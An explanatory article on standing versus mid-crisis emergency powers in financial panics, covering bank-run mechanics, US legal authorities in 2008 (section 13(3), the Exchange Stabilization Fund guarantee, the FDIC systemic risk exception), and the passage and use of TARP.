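# Standing Emergency Authority versus Powers Granted During a Financial Crisis

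## How financial panics are fought, and where the power to fight them comes from

A financial panic is a rush by depositors and other short-term lenders to take their money out of banks and similar firms before everyone else does. Governments fight panics with emergency powers, such as the power to make central bank loans, issue guarantees or buy bank shares. Some of these powers are standing authority, which a legislature enacted before the crisis in which officials use it. Others are mid-crisis grants, which a legislature or government creates during the panic. People have long disputed how much a country should rely on each. The crisis of 2007–09 reopened the dispute, above all in the United States, where officials began with few powers, obtained large ones in October 2008 and had lost several of them by the end of 2010.

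### What a run does to a balance sheet

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment and lend most of the money for years at a time. Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in sound loans, which the borrowers will repay in full. It owes its depositors $92 million. The remaining $8 million is equity, the owners' stake, which absorbs losses first. The bank's assets exceed its debts, but it can pay out only $10 million today.

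Now a rumour spreads and depositors ask for $50 million. The bank hands over its cash and must raise another $40 million by evening. Loans are hard to sell in a hurry, because a buyer has no time to check the borrowers and knows the bank must sell. If buyers pay 80 cents on the dollar, the bank has to sell $50 million of loans to raise the $40 million.

| $ million | Before the run | After the run |
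|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 0 |
| Loans | 90 | 40 |
| Deposits | 92 | 42 |
| Equity | 8 | −2 |

A firm is illiquid when it cannot raise cash in time, and insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. The rumour made this bank illiquid, and the forced sale then left it insolvent, though no borrower had missed a payment. Depositors who stayed now have claims of $42 million on a bank with $40 million of loans and no cash, so those who ran were right to do so.

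This is why a run can be self-fulfilling. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) illustrates this with the standard model of bank runs, which Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. A hundred people deposit $1 each. The bank's assets are worth $100 if it liquidates them early and $200 if it waits. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need cash early withdraw, the other 75 get about $1.81 each by waiting, so they wait. But a depositor who expects more than 56 of the 100 to withdraw will do better to join them, and if 79 withdraw, the bank runs out before it has paid them all. Both outcomes are stable, and the quality of the assets is the same in each. Diamond points out that even a false newspaper story could start a run, because readers who know it is false may still expect others to act on it.

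A bank run can happen very fast. Lang and Saphir (2023), in *Speed of US bank failures to play starring role in Fed, FDIC*, reported that Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender, lost $42 billion of deposits in 24 hours in March 2023, with another $100 billion in withdrawals queued. The bank went from operating to being seized by regulators in roughly 36 hours.

A fire sale at one firm also hurts others that hold similar assets. Once a desperate seller accepts 80 cents on the dollar, the market may value their assets at 80 cents too. Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2008 and then the US Treasury, argues in *Are We Safe Yet?* (2016) that such prices can make large parts of the financial system look insolvent, and that the spiral of forced sales and falling prices does not correct itself. Runs also happen outside commercial banks, which made up slightly less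 than half of the US financial system in 2007, according to *The Early Phases of the Financial Crisis* (Geithner 2019). The rest, including investment banks, money market funds and insurers such as AIG, had neither deposit insurance nor routine access to central bank loans.

### How often the firm was sound to begin with

The imaginary bank is a flattering case. Most banks that fail look worse.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, separate the two conditions with a formula. Write C for cash, L for loans, D for deposits and θ for what each dollar of loans will eventually pay back, interest included. The bank is insolvent, whatever its depositors do, if θ is below (D − C)/L. For the imaginary bank, this threshold is 82/90, or about 91 cents. If closing the bank would destroy a share ρ of the value of its loans, a run can bring it down whenever θ is below (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L),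 which is about $1.14 for a ρ of 20 per cent. Between 91 cents and $1.14, the bank's survival depends on what depositors believe about each other. Below 91 cents, the bank will fail even without a run, and a run affects only the timing.

In more than 160 years of US records, Correia and colleagues find that banks that failed, with or without a run, were almost always weak beforehand, with thin capital, poor earnings or a reliance on expensive funding. Before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, creditors of failed banks got back 75 cents on the dollar on average. By the formula, a bank with that recovery rate would have been solvent only if closure had destroyed a quarter of the value of its remaining assets. Liberty Street Economics' *Bank Failures* (2026), a summary by the same economists, adds that federal examiners cited runs or lack of liquidity in fewer than 20 of over 2,000 reports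 on why banks had failed.

Much of this evidence concerns individual banks before 1934, and the Great Depression is a partial exception. Correia and colleagues also acknowledge that runs do harm in ways other than closing banks, and may matter much more in the most severe crises. The findings therefore do not refute Geithner, who is concerned with how a panic affects the whole system, but they are evidence against any plan that relies on central bank loans alone. According to Liberty Street Economics, targeted liquidity support has never resolved bank distress in this century without some restructuring of balance sheets as well.

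The distinction is hard for officials to use during a panic anyway, because the loans' value depends partly on whether the panic stops.

### Lending, guaranteeing, injecting capital, winding up

**Lending** is the oldest remedy. A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends against collateral when private lenders will not. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian editor of *The Economist*, gave the classic rule that in a panic it should lend freely against good securities, at a penalty rate. If the imaginary bank can borrow its $40 million against its loans, it sells nothing and keeps its $8 million of equity, less the interest. In the model of Correia and colleagues, a bank that can borrow against the full value of its loans is safe from self-fulfilling runs. But borrowing adds a dollar of debt for every dollar of cash, so if the loans are really worth only 85 cents on the dollar, the bank remains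 insolvent.

With a **guarantee**, the state promises to pay a firm's creditors if the firm does not. Creditors who believe the promise have no reason to run, so guaranteeing a sound firm may cost nothing. If the firm is unsound, however, the state has committed itself to losses of unknown size.

To **inject capital**, the state buys shares. If it puts $10 million of new equity into the imaginary bank, the bank's cash rises to $20 million and its debts don't change. The two thresholds fall to 80 cents and $1, so a bank with 85-cent loans is solvent again, and one with sound loans is no longer vulnerable to a self-fulfilling run. The state becomes an owner, which means it is repaid only after every creditor.

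**Winding a firm up**, which lawyers call resolution, means officials take control of it, decide who bears the losses, and sell or close its business in an order that limits damage elsewhere. An ordinary bankruptcy court has the narrower job of satisfying the creditors.

Practitioners value some of these tools more than others. At a 2016 event on contagion held by Brookings, a Washington research institute, one speaker credited loans, guarantees and capital with stopping the 2008 crisis and dismissed the new resolution procedures as a "prayer". Geithner wants all four tools to be available.

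### Why each of these needs its own law

Three US bodies share the work of fighting financial panics. The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank, which sets interest rates and lends to banks. The Treasury is the finance ministry. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and takes over failed banks.

Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018), the chief lawyers of the Fed, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, describe what the law let them do in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response*. They start with a rule that the public often gets backwards: a private company may do whatever the law does not prohibit, but "the government has the ability to do only what the law permits". Authority to do one of the four things therefore does not include authority to do the others.

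A loan differs from capital in that a lender expects repayment, while a shareholder accepts the risk of loss. Alvarez and colleagues reason that if a central bank pays out money without reasonably expecting all of it back, the shortfall is a grant or a capital injection, whatever it is called in the contract. A central bank with authority only to lend therefore cannot save an insolvent firm by making it a very large loan against poor collateral. An unlimited guarantee raises the same problem, since nobody can say how much collateral would cover it. The distinction also matters politically, because a legislature that has agreed to secured lending has not thereby agreed to own banks.

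In 2007 the Fed could lend, and the FDIC could insure deposits and close banks. No part of the US government could inject capital into any financial firm, as Geithner recalls, and none could wind up a large firm that was not a bank.

Even when the powers exist, officials may have to combine several. GAO's *Bank Regulation*, a review by the audit office of Congress, describes a case from March 2023. The FDIC and the Fed judged that leaving large deposits uninsured would probably cause more runs, and the Treasury secretary made the formal finding that allowed a guarantee. The Fed separately opened an emergency lending programme under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which also required the Treasury's approval.

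### Three places the power can come from

Officials can use standing authority as soon as a panic starts. Depositors can also know about it beforehand, which may prevent a run, as deposit insurance does. But standing authority can become outdated. Alvarez and colleagues note that most of the powers US officials held in 2007 grew out of earlier crises at deposit-taking banks, but the new crisis first appeared in markets and firms that had barely existed when Congress wrote the laws granting those powers.

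Officials can also stretch an old statute to a new use. In September 2008 investors were fleeing money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which many savers treat like bank accounts. The Treasury had no express power to guarantee these funds, but it controlled the Exchange Stabilization Fund, about $50 billion meant for currency operations. Its lawyers reasoned that the runs could spread financial stress abroad and push down the dollar, so the Treasury used the fund to back a guarantee. Alvarez and colleagues call this novel but well within the secretary's discretion, though one of the three, Hoyt, was the Treasury's general counsel at the time and is judging his own department's work. Stretching a statute can be nearly as quick as using a power designed for the purpose, but no legislature has voted for the new use, and a court may later disagree with the lawyers.

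A legislature can also grant emergency powers during a crisis. The best-known case is the Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP, the $700 billion rescue power that Congress granted in October 2008. A legislature acting in the crisis can see what it is dealing with, and its vote gives the rescue a democratic mandate that an old statute may lack. But it also acts late. When Congress approved TARP, the crisis was more than a year old, and Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, had been bankrupt for over two weeks. Alvarez and colleagues conclude that tools added during a crisis typically come too late, and that having them in place beforehand costs less.

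### What speaks against being ready

A bank can fail in 36 hours, which is a reason for officials to hold all four powers permanently. The main objection is moral hazard, the extra risk-taking by those who expect others to bear their losses. The owners of the imaginary bank can lose at most their $8 million, and they keep whatever a gamble earns. Any further loss falls on depositors, who therefore have some reason to watch the bank or demand more interest from a reckless one. Once they expect the state to pay, they can stop watching, and the bank can fund riskier loans as cheaply as safe ones. Defenders of broad powers acknowledge this. In *Firefighting*, Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson (2019), who led much of the US response, accept that rescues create some moral hazard but hold that a collapse of the system is much worse.

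A government's promise never to rescue anyone suffers from time inconsistency, meaning that the promise is best to make beforehand but no longer best to keep once a crisis comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once the houses are up, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then protects them. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* retells the example and applies the same reasoning to bailing out flood victims, where a government's assurance that it won't help this time may convince nobody.

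Two remedies follow from the example. One is to forbid the building, which in finance means limiting the risks banks may take and setting minimum levels of equity. The other is a binding rule that removes officials' power to carry out rescues. That rule is weaker than it looks, because the legislature can restore the power in the middle of the next panic, and bankers who remember October 2008 know that it might.

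Legitimacy is a separate worry. Bernanke and colleagues report that the US financial rescue programmes as a whole earned taxpayers a profit, but say they understand why many Americans regard the response as neither successful nor legitimate. Millions lost jobs or homes while the rescue helped some of the people who had caused the crisis. Officials could also abuse a standing power by declaring an emergency where there is none or favouring a well-connected firm. They could move billions over a weekend, leaving a legislature little chance to object before the money has gone.

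Anyone drafting such a law must decide how much power to grant in advance, and on what conditions. Alvarez and colleagues suggest a "wide and mighty arsenal" under governance rules strict enough to confine its use to real emergencies, but they do not specify those rules.

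## Checking whether existing powers reach the crisis: the United States in 2008

When a panic starts, officials' lawyers must quickly work out what the law already allows. For each remedy (lending, guaranteeing, injecting capital, winding up) and each kind of firm, they need to know which agency may act, what it must determine first, who must agree and where the money will come from. Alvarez and colleagues drew up such an inventory for the United States as of 2007 and judged the powers few, narrow and in some cases antiquated.

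| | Banks | Other financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lend | Fed, at any time, against collateral | Fed, in an emergency, under section 13(3) |
| Guarantee | FDIC, for deposits up to $100,000; more only under the systemic risk exception | Nobody had an express power |
| Inject capital | Nobody | Nobody |
| Wind up | FDIC | Nobody; the firm went to a bankruptcy court |

Other officials had little power to help. The president could close every bank in the country by declaring a bank holiday. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, could halt trading but had no money to lend. The Fed also could not rescue an investment bank by lending to a bank under the same ownership, because the Federal Reserve Act limits how much a bank may pass on to its sister companies. Britain, Switzerland and France, by contrast, already had the power to inject capital.

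The entry for capital in banks slightly understates the existing powers. *To the Edge* (Wallach 2015), a political scientist's history of the rescues, quotes a provision that let the FDIC buy the "assets or securities" of an insured bank in some circumstances, which seems to cover shares. But the FDIC normally had to choose the course that cost its insurance fund least, and the provision did not cover investment banks or insurers.

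### A clause from 1932

Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in July 1932. President Hoover urged the Fed to start lending widely at once, but it did not. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) counts 123 loans by 1936, worth $1.5 million in all, to borrowers including a vegetable farmer and a typewriter manufacturer. The Fed then made no loan to a non-bank under the section until 2008.

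Congress meanwhile loosened the terms. The original text required every loan to be both secured by collateral and endorsed, meaning that someone else promised to repay it if the borrower did not. From 1935 either was enough. Borrowers also had to offer the kinds of debt that the Fed accepted from banks, which were debts arising from farming, industry or trade. This shut out stockbrokers. Congress dropped the condition in 1991, and Senator Christopher Dodd, who sponsored the change, said it would let the Fed lend to securities firms in a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress also allowed the Fed's Board to act with fewer than the usual five votes if the available members were unanimous and found immediate action necessary.

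By 2008 the clause had five conditions:

1. At least five of the Board's seven members had to find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent". The law did not define the phrase, and the Fed applied it to the economy in general, not to the individual borrower.
2. The Fed had to "discount" notes, which its lawyers read as making a loan. The borrower could be "any individual, partnership, or corporation".
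3. The loan had to be endorsed, or else secured "to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank that made it.
4. The interest rate had to follow the rules for ordinary Fed loans to banks, which call for rates that accommodate "commerce and business".
5. The Reserve Bank needed evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks.

The clause set no ceiling on the amount and no time limit, and the Fed did not need the Treasury's consent. Under the third condition, the Reserve Bank itself decided how much collateral was enough. An earlier version of the proposal would have given the lending power to a different agency and required loans to be "fully and adequately" secured, but Congress left those words out of section 13(3). The Fed's lawyers still read section 13(3) as requiring a reasonable expectation of full repayment. American courts were unlikely to test that reading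 because they have generally declined to review the central bank's monetary decisions.

### Bear Stearns and the missing vote

Bear Stearns, an investment bank, began the week of March 10, 2008 with $18 billion in cash. By Thursday night it had almost none, because lenders had stopped renewing the very short-term loans that financed its business.

When the Fed's Board met early on Friday, two of its seven seats were vacant and one governor was travelling and could not be reached. The remaining four used the emergency voting rule to approve a loan by 4 votes to 0. Without the 2001 change, the vacancies and the absence would have left them one vote short.

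The Fed lent $12.9 billion against $13.8 billion of Bear Stearns assets. It sent the money through JPMorgan Chase, a commercial bank it could have lent to without invoking section 13(3). But JPMorgan would owe nothing if Bear failed to repay, so the Board treated Bear as the real borrower and met the stricter conditions of section 13(3).

This kept Bear from failing before the weekend, when JPMorgan agreed to buy it, but only if the Fed took on the risk of some $30 billion of assets that were hard to value. Under the final terms, the New York Fed created a company, Maiden Lane LLC, to buy the assets. The New York Fed lent the company $28.8 billion, and JPMorgan lent it another $1 billion. Formally, the Fed had made a secured loan to a corporation, as the statute required.

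In substance, the Fed had come close to buying the assets. Leaving interest aside, if they had brought in $27 billion, JPMorgan would have lost its $1 billion and the Fed $1.8 billion. If they had brought in $33 billion, the Fed would have kept the $3.2 billion surplus. An ordinary lender gets its money back with interest, and any further gain belongs to the owner. Vincent Reinhart, a former senior Fed official whom Wallach quotes, said the arrangement looked like equity. Critics also asked how a company the Fed had just created could have been refused credit elsewhere, as the fifth condition required.

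Alvarez and colleagues defend the structure on practical grounds, saying it let the Fed decide when to sell the assets, publish their value every week and have outside accountants audit them. They add that the Fed expected to be repaid in full, and it was, with interest, by June 2012. The repayment supports the Fed's judgement of the assets, but it doesn't establish whether the transaction was a loan.

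One law, the Anti-Deficiency Act, did stop Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, from putting his department formally behind the Fed's deal, because it forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated. He wrote a letter of support instead. Timothy Geithner also pressed JPMorgan to buy, and Paulson pressed it to pay a low price. Wallach calls this kind of influence soft power. It did much to shape the deal, though no inventory of legal authority includes it.

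### AIG, and what counts as security

AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, had promised to compensate other firms for losses on mortgage securities. As the securities lost value and AIG's credit rating fell, its contracts required it to hand over more collateral. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, 2008, and whether the Fed could lawfully have saved it is still in dispute. The next day, the Federal Reserve Board approved an $85 billion credit line for AIG.

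AIG could pledge all its assets, including shares in several healthy insurance subsidiaries, so the Fed's lawyers regarded the loan as secured. The terms were new, because the Fed demanded a stake of nearly 80 per cent in the company on top of interest of about 12.5 per cent. Section 13(3) does not mention shares, but the lawyers argued that the power to lend includes the power to charge for risk, and that commercial banks often take a stake when they lend to a troubled company. AIG shareholders later challenged this in court and lost.

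The credit line was not enough, so in October the Fed agreed to give AIG up to $37.8 billion in cash in return for investment-grade securities. The contract described the Fed as borrowing the securities, even though the clause allows the Fed only to lend. In November the Fed followed the Maiden Lane model and announced two more companies to buy troubled assets connected with AIG.

| Company | Fed loan | Junior loan, first to bear losses | Fall in asset value before the Fed lost money |
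|---|---|---|---|
| Maiden Lane (Bear Stearns) | $28.8 billion | $1 billion from JPMorgan | 3% |
| Maiden Lane II (AIG) | $19.5 billion | $1 billion from AIG | 5% |
| Maiden Lane III (AIG) | $24.3 billion | $5 billion from AIG | 17% |

Each percentage is the junior loan divided by the company's total funding. A cushion of 3 or 5 per cent was thin for mortgage assets in 2008. The lawyers answered that the Fed had bought at depressed prices and, as a central bank, could wait for a recovery.

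The Fed stretched the requirement of security furthest in the market for commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies use to pay their running costs. In October 2008 it lent to another company it had created, which bought this paper directly from the issuers. Much of the paper had no collateral behind it, so issuers of that paper paid an extra fee of one percentage point into a pool that would cover defaults. Alvarez and colleagues explain the reasoning: an endorsement is a promise to pay if the borrower does not, and insurance is much the same, so a pool of insurance premiums could satisfy the statute. The pool could have absorbed only modest losses. By January 2009 the company held about $350 billion of paper, more than a fifth of the market. It closed in 2010 with a profit of about $5 billion.

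### A currency fund for money market savers

The Reserve Primary Fund, the oldest money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. This was only 1.2 per cent of its assets, but investors expected every share to be worth exactly $1. They asked for $10.8 billion back on the day Lehman failed and another $29 billion the next day, when the fund cut its share value to 97 cents. Investors withdrew about $170 billion from money market funds that week. The funds were major buyers of commercial paper, so companies with no ties to Lehman risked being unable to pay their staff.

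Because of the Anti-Deficiency Act, the Treasury needed money that Congress had already made available, and the Exchange Stabilization Fund was the only such source. The Treasury's lawyers had to tie the guarantee to the dollar and find wording in the statute that covered a guarantee. The Gold Reserve Act of 1934 had created the fund, and a 1970 amendment to the act let the fund deal in "other instruments of credit and securities" as well as gold and foreign currency. The lawyers treated a guarantee as one of these instruments. The Treasury needed only the president's approval, and no court had ever interpreted the statute because nobody had been able to sue.

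Robert Hoyt, the Treasury's general counsel, later called the link to exchange rates "a bit of a legal stretch" (quoted in Wallach). The remark is franker than the chapter Hoyt wrote with Alvarez and Baxter.

The Treasury announced the programme on September 19. Participating funds paid a premium, and the guarantee covered only money already invested on that day. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, had insisted on this limit because bank customers might otherwise have moved their savings into funds with unlimited cover. The programme attracted 1,486 funds with assets of $3.2 trillion. The $50 billion behind the guarantee was less than two cents for each dollar covered, but investors believed the guarantee, the run stopped and the Treasury never paid a claim.

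### Guaranteeing the banks' debt

The systemic risk exception dates from a 1991 law that required the FDIC to handle each failed bank in the way that cost its insurance fund least. That usually means letting large depositors and bondholders take losses. According to the FDIC's *Crisis and Response*, the law allowed an exception when a bank's failure would endanger the financial system.

Before the FDIC can use the exception, at least two-thirds of its board and two-thirds of the Fed's Board must recommend it in writing, and the Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must then find that the cheapest course would do serious economic harm (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The FDIC can recover any losses afterwards through a special charge on banks.

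Officials first made this finding in September 2008 for Wachovia, one of the country's largest banks. Wells Fargo then bought Wachovia without government help. Two weeks after the Wachovia finding, officials applied the exception to the whole banking system. European governments had begun guaranteeing their own banks, and the Treasury feared that money would move to wherever it seemed best protected. The FDIC's *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program* describes about ten days of debate between the three agencies, most of it over the weekend of October 11 and 12.

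Under the resulting programme, the FDIC guaranteed new senior bank debt for up to three years and removed the insurance limit on accounts that pay no interest, which businesses use for payrolls and bills. Earlier that month, Congress had raised the general limit from $100,000 to $250,000 but declined to go further.

Richard Carnell, who had been senior counsel to the Senate Banking Committee when Congress amended the deposit insurance law in the early 1990s, objected that the provision concerned the FDIC's dealings with particular banks. He said that using it for all banks "turned the statute on its head". The Congressional Research Service also describes the exception as clearly a tool for dealing with failing banks, which officials used for programmes open to healthy ones. The guarantee also covered some companies that were not banks. The largest user was General Electric's finance arm,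 which was affiliated with two small savings institutions in Utah and had more than $70 billion of guaranteed debt.

The voting rule therefore limited haste and the power of any single agency, but it did not keep the power to its original purpose. Three bodies that all want to stop a panic may well agree to read the law broadly. GAO was also concerned that officials might be making these decisions with less transparency and accountability than Congress had intended.

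The guarantee was nevertheless a financial success. It covered more than $300 billion of bank debt and brought in over $10 billion in fees.

### Legal is one thing, accepted another

Wallach asks why the public tolerated some of these improvisations and not others. He defines legitimacy as what people accept in practice, regardless of what they ought to accept, and judges it from hearings, press commentary and polls. Legitimacy tends to come from legality, democratic approval, trust in the people in charge, and accountability afterwards. He argues that a government can do without any one of these, so legality is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy.

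His best evidence comes from two cases. The money market guarantee rested on perhaps the weakest legal argument of the crisis, and almost nobody objected. In *Questioning the Legality and Legitimacy of Responses to the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2015), Brookings' transcript of a discussion of the book, he said the guarantee's legal explanation was at best a fig leaf. In March 2009, by contrast, AIG paid its staff hundreds of millions of dollars in retention bonuses. The contracts predated the new limits on such pay, and the government concluded that it had to honour them. The payments were lawful, but they provoked more anger than anything else in the crisis, and the House of Representatives passed a 90 per cent tax on them.

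The bonuses show convincingly that legality is not sufficient for legitimacy. The case that legality is unnecessary is weaker. The guarantee cost taxpayers nothing and few people had heard of it, so the lack of objection may reflect ignorance more than consent. Wallach acknowledges this difficulty, stressing how little attention most people pay to such decisions, and he offers no rigorous measure of legitimacy. His summary of the episode, that nothing succeeds like success, is also of limited use to an official who must decide before knowing the outcome.

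Wallach finds that clear prohibitions still constrained officials during the crisis. The Anti-Deficiency Act shaped both the Bear Stearns deal and the search that led to the currency fund. New York Fed staff considered letting AIG's parent company fail while keeping its subsidiaries alive, but dropped the idea because they thought it needed an act of Congress. Wallach therefore recommends that legislatures explicitly ban whatever they do not want and create a capped emergency fund of $50 billion to $100 billion, which officials could spend at their discretion but would have to account for immediately. Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who spoke at the same event, opposed the fund. He argued that spending taxpayers' money should require going through Congress, which he thought had acted quickly enough in 2008.

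### How much the old statutes missed

Alvarez and colleagues conclude that emergency powers must either be updated as the financial system changes or be broad enough to still work when it does. They say the old laws fell short in 2008 because Congress had designed them for banks.

Section 13(3), which had produced $1.5 million of loans in the Depression, supported $710 billion of credit at its peak in November 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service, borrowers repaid all of it with interest and the Fed earned more than $30 billion, although some of the loans had exposed taxpayers to greater risk than ordinary lending to banks. Congress had also considered non-banks before the crisis, when it rewrote the clause in 1991 with securities firms in mind.

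So existing powers were limited more in the type of help they allowed than in the type of firm they covered. Broad phrases such as "any individual, partnership, or corporation" let lawyers justify a loan to almost anyone, but they provided no procedure for winding up an insurer. The Fed could take shares in AIG as part of the price of a loan, but it could not buy new shares to rebuild a firm's equity. Changing only the list of eligible borrowers would not have addressed the worst problem of 2008.

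Relying on generous readings of existing powers also creates problems that the repayment figures do not measure. Firms cannot predict what officials will do. On the evening that Bear Stearns agreed to its sale, the Fed opened a lending programme for investment banks that Bear's executives believed might have saved the firm. Political consent can be just as hard to predict. In July 2008 Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee on financial services, privately told Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, to take an expansive view of their powers and not to ask for new ones until they were sure of getting them. In September, on learning that the Fed had $800 billion available, Frank said that no unelected person should be able to spend that much as he sees fit. Congress later narrowed several of the powers that officials had stretched.

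Andrew Levin, a former Fed economist who also spoke at the Brookings event, proposed that agencies run stress tests on themselves months or years before a crisis. They would imagine what could go wrong, list the tools they would need, and ask whether the law would have to change. If US officials had done this in 2006 with a large insurer as the example, they would have quickly found the gaps in the inventory.

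By September 18, 2008, AIG was relying on an $85 billion credit line from the Federal Reserve, and investors were pulling billions of dollars a day out of money market funds. Paulson and Bernanke believed they had almost exhausted their powers under existing law, and that evening they asked the leaders of Congress for more.

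## Obtaining new powers during a panic: the 2008 rescue law and the Swiss decrees of 2023

Paulson and Bernanke asked Congress for new powers on September 18, 2008, and Congress granted them fifteen days later. In March 2023 the Swiss government, facing a run on Credit Suisse, gave itself new powers by decree in four days, and parliament voted only afterwards. American officials had no comparable power to issue decrees, so they had to win a vote first.

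### Forty days from the request to the first capital

Treasury staff had sketched a bank rescue plan in April 2008, and in July Congress had let the government take over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But officials had no bill ready in mid-September, so they wrote one in two days.

| Date in 2008 | Event | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| September 18 | Paulson and Bernanke ask congressional leaders for new powers | 0 |
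| September 20 | The Treasury sends Congress a three-page draft | 2 |
| September 29 | The House rejects a longer bill, 205 to 228 | 11 |
| October 1 | The Senate passes a revised version, 74 to 25 | 13 |
| October 3 | The House passes it, 263 to 171, and President Bush signs it | 15 |
| October 14 | The Treasury announces that it will buy $250 billion of bank shares | 26 |
| October 28 | The Treasury pays the first $115 billion to eight banks | 40 |

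The draft would have let the Treasury secretary buy mortgages and mortgage securities on whatever terms the secretary chose, and hold up to $700 billion of them. According to The Washington Times (2008), Paulson argued that banks would not lend until somebody dealt with these assets, and that pensions and payrolls across the country would suffer.

On the day the House rejected the bill, the Dow Jones index lost 777.68 points, or 6.98 per cent, its largest one-day point fall to that date. The broader S&P 500 fell 8.79 per cent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). It is hard to say how much of this the vote caused, because investors were also reacting to the forced sale of Wachovia and to government rescues of several European banks. Picayune Item's *Shocking defeat for econ bailout; record stock dip* (2008) reported that stocks had begun to drop before the result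 was official. The S&P 500 regained more than half of its loss the next day.

The defeat also came five weeks before the election, and the House had planned to adjourn for the year. PBS (2008) reported that afternoon that it was unclear whether leaders would keep members in Washington. If the panic had started two weeks later, the Treasury might have had to ask for Congress to be recalled during the campaign.

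The Senate revived the plan by attaching it to a bill already under consideration. ThinkAdvisor's *House Passes Rescue Plan* (2008) lists the main additions, including an increase in deposit insurance to $250,000, which was relevant to the panic. Others, such as extensions of expiring business and energy tax breaks, were unrelated concessions made to help pass an urgent bill that had already failed once.

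### What the bargaining changed

The result was the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which created TARP. It differed from the first draft in almost every important term.

| | Draft of September 20 | Law of October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $700 billion, available at once | $250 billion at once, $100 billion when the president certified a need, $350 billion unless Congress blocked it within 15 days |
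| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgages and securities based on them | The same, plus any other financial instrument if the secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, judged the purchase necessary for stability |
| Review by courts | None | Courts could set aside arbitrary or unlawful decisions |
| Oversight | Regular reports to Congress | Reports, an oversight board of senior officials, a special inspector general, a congressional panel and GAO audits |
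| Executive pay | No limits | Limits at firms that took part |
| Expiry | Two years after enactment | End of 2009, which the secretary could extend to two years after enactment |

The Washington Times (2008) also counts relief for homeowners struggling with their mortgages among the changes that lawmakers called improvements.

Oversight was the clearest gain. Under the draft, Congress would have depended on what the Treasury chose to tell it. The law instead created oversight bodies with their own staff and the power to demand records. One of them, the special inspector general, was still investigating fraud by recipients of the money more than a decade later.

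The Treasury itself had proposed a two-year sunset, meaning that the power would lapse after two years unless someone renewed it. Congress set an earlier date but let the Treasury secretary restore the original limit, and Timothy Geithner, who held the office by then, did so in December 2009.

The instalments gave Congress less control than they appear to. To block the last $350 billion, both chambers had to pass a resolution, which the president could veto, so opponents in effect needed two-thirds of each chamber. When President Bush requested the money in January 2009 on behalf of the incoming president, Barack Obama, the Senate declined to block it. The House voted against releasing it a week later, when its vote could no longer have any effect. But the procedure forced a second public debate before the Treasury could spend the other half.

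The pay limits were modest at first. Among other things, they restricted severance payments and ended the tax deduction for senior executives' pay above $500,000. Congress tightened them in February 2009, too late to cover the contracts behind the AIG bonuses.

### From mortgages to bank shares

Widening the list of assets the Treasury could buy had the largest practical effect. Paulson told a Senate committee on September 23 that governments buy bank shares after a failure, and that the Treasury's plan was meant to prevent one. Three weeks later, the Treasury was using the wider authority to buy bank shares.

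The imaginary bank shows why. It has $10 million in cash, $90 million of loans and $92 million of deposits. If the loans are really worth 85 cents on the dollar, the bank is $5.5 million short of what it owes.

If the state buys some of the loans at 85 cents on the dollar, the bank swaps loans for cash of equal value and remains $5.5 million short. The purchase raises the bank's equity only if the state overpays. At 95 cents, the state overpays by 10 cents for each dollar of loans, so it must buy $55 million of loans, at a cost of about $52 million, to bring the bank's equity up to zero. If the state instead puts $10 million into new shares, the bank has $4.5 million of equity.

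A limited sum goes much further when it buys bank shares than when it buys troubled assets. Asset purchases make more sense if the loans are sound and only panic has depressed their price, because the state can then pay more than the market price without overpaying. The US Treasury originally took this view, but it would also have had to price thousands of different securities, which would have taken weeks. Britain, which had enacted temporary powers over failing banks in February, announced a capital programme on October 8, and the US Treasury followed six days later.

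Nine large banks agreed to take a total of $125 billion, though Merrill Lynch received its money later because it was being sold. The Treasury bought preferred shares, which normally carry no vote and receive dividends before ordinary shares. They paid 5 per cent a year for five years and 9 per cent after that, an increase meant to encourage banks to buy them back. In November Paulson dropped the plan to buy mortgage assets.

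The switch complicates the argument that the vote gave the rescue a democratic mandate. Congress had debated a plan to buy mortgages, and within eleven days officials had announced a different one. The law's text clearly allowed the change, and Alvarez and colleagues credit officials with "interpretive agility" in their use of TARP. Officials stretched the law furthest in December. The Senate failed to pass a separate rescue for the car industry, and eight days later President Bush announced $17.4 billion of TARP loans for General Motors and Chrysler, although the law referred to financial institutions. A legislature that grants broad powers in a hurry can therefore find them used for something it has just declined to approve.

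### What the delay cost

Congress took thirteen of the forty days. The defeat of September 29 added only four of these, since the bill passed on October 3. The Treasury took the other twenty-seven: two to draft the bill, eleven to settle and announce the share purchases, and fourteen to complete the first of them. Standing authority would have eliminated the thirteen days in Congress and perhaps some of the Treasury's, because officials could have prepared contracts in advance.

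The crisis worsened in the meantime. On September 25 regulators seized Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history. The S&P 500 closed at 1,207 on the day of the request, 1,099 on the day the law passed, and 899 a week later. The request itself may have done some harm, because Paulson could hardly make the case to Congress without telling investors that his existing powers were not enough.

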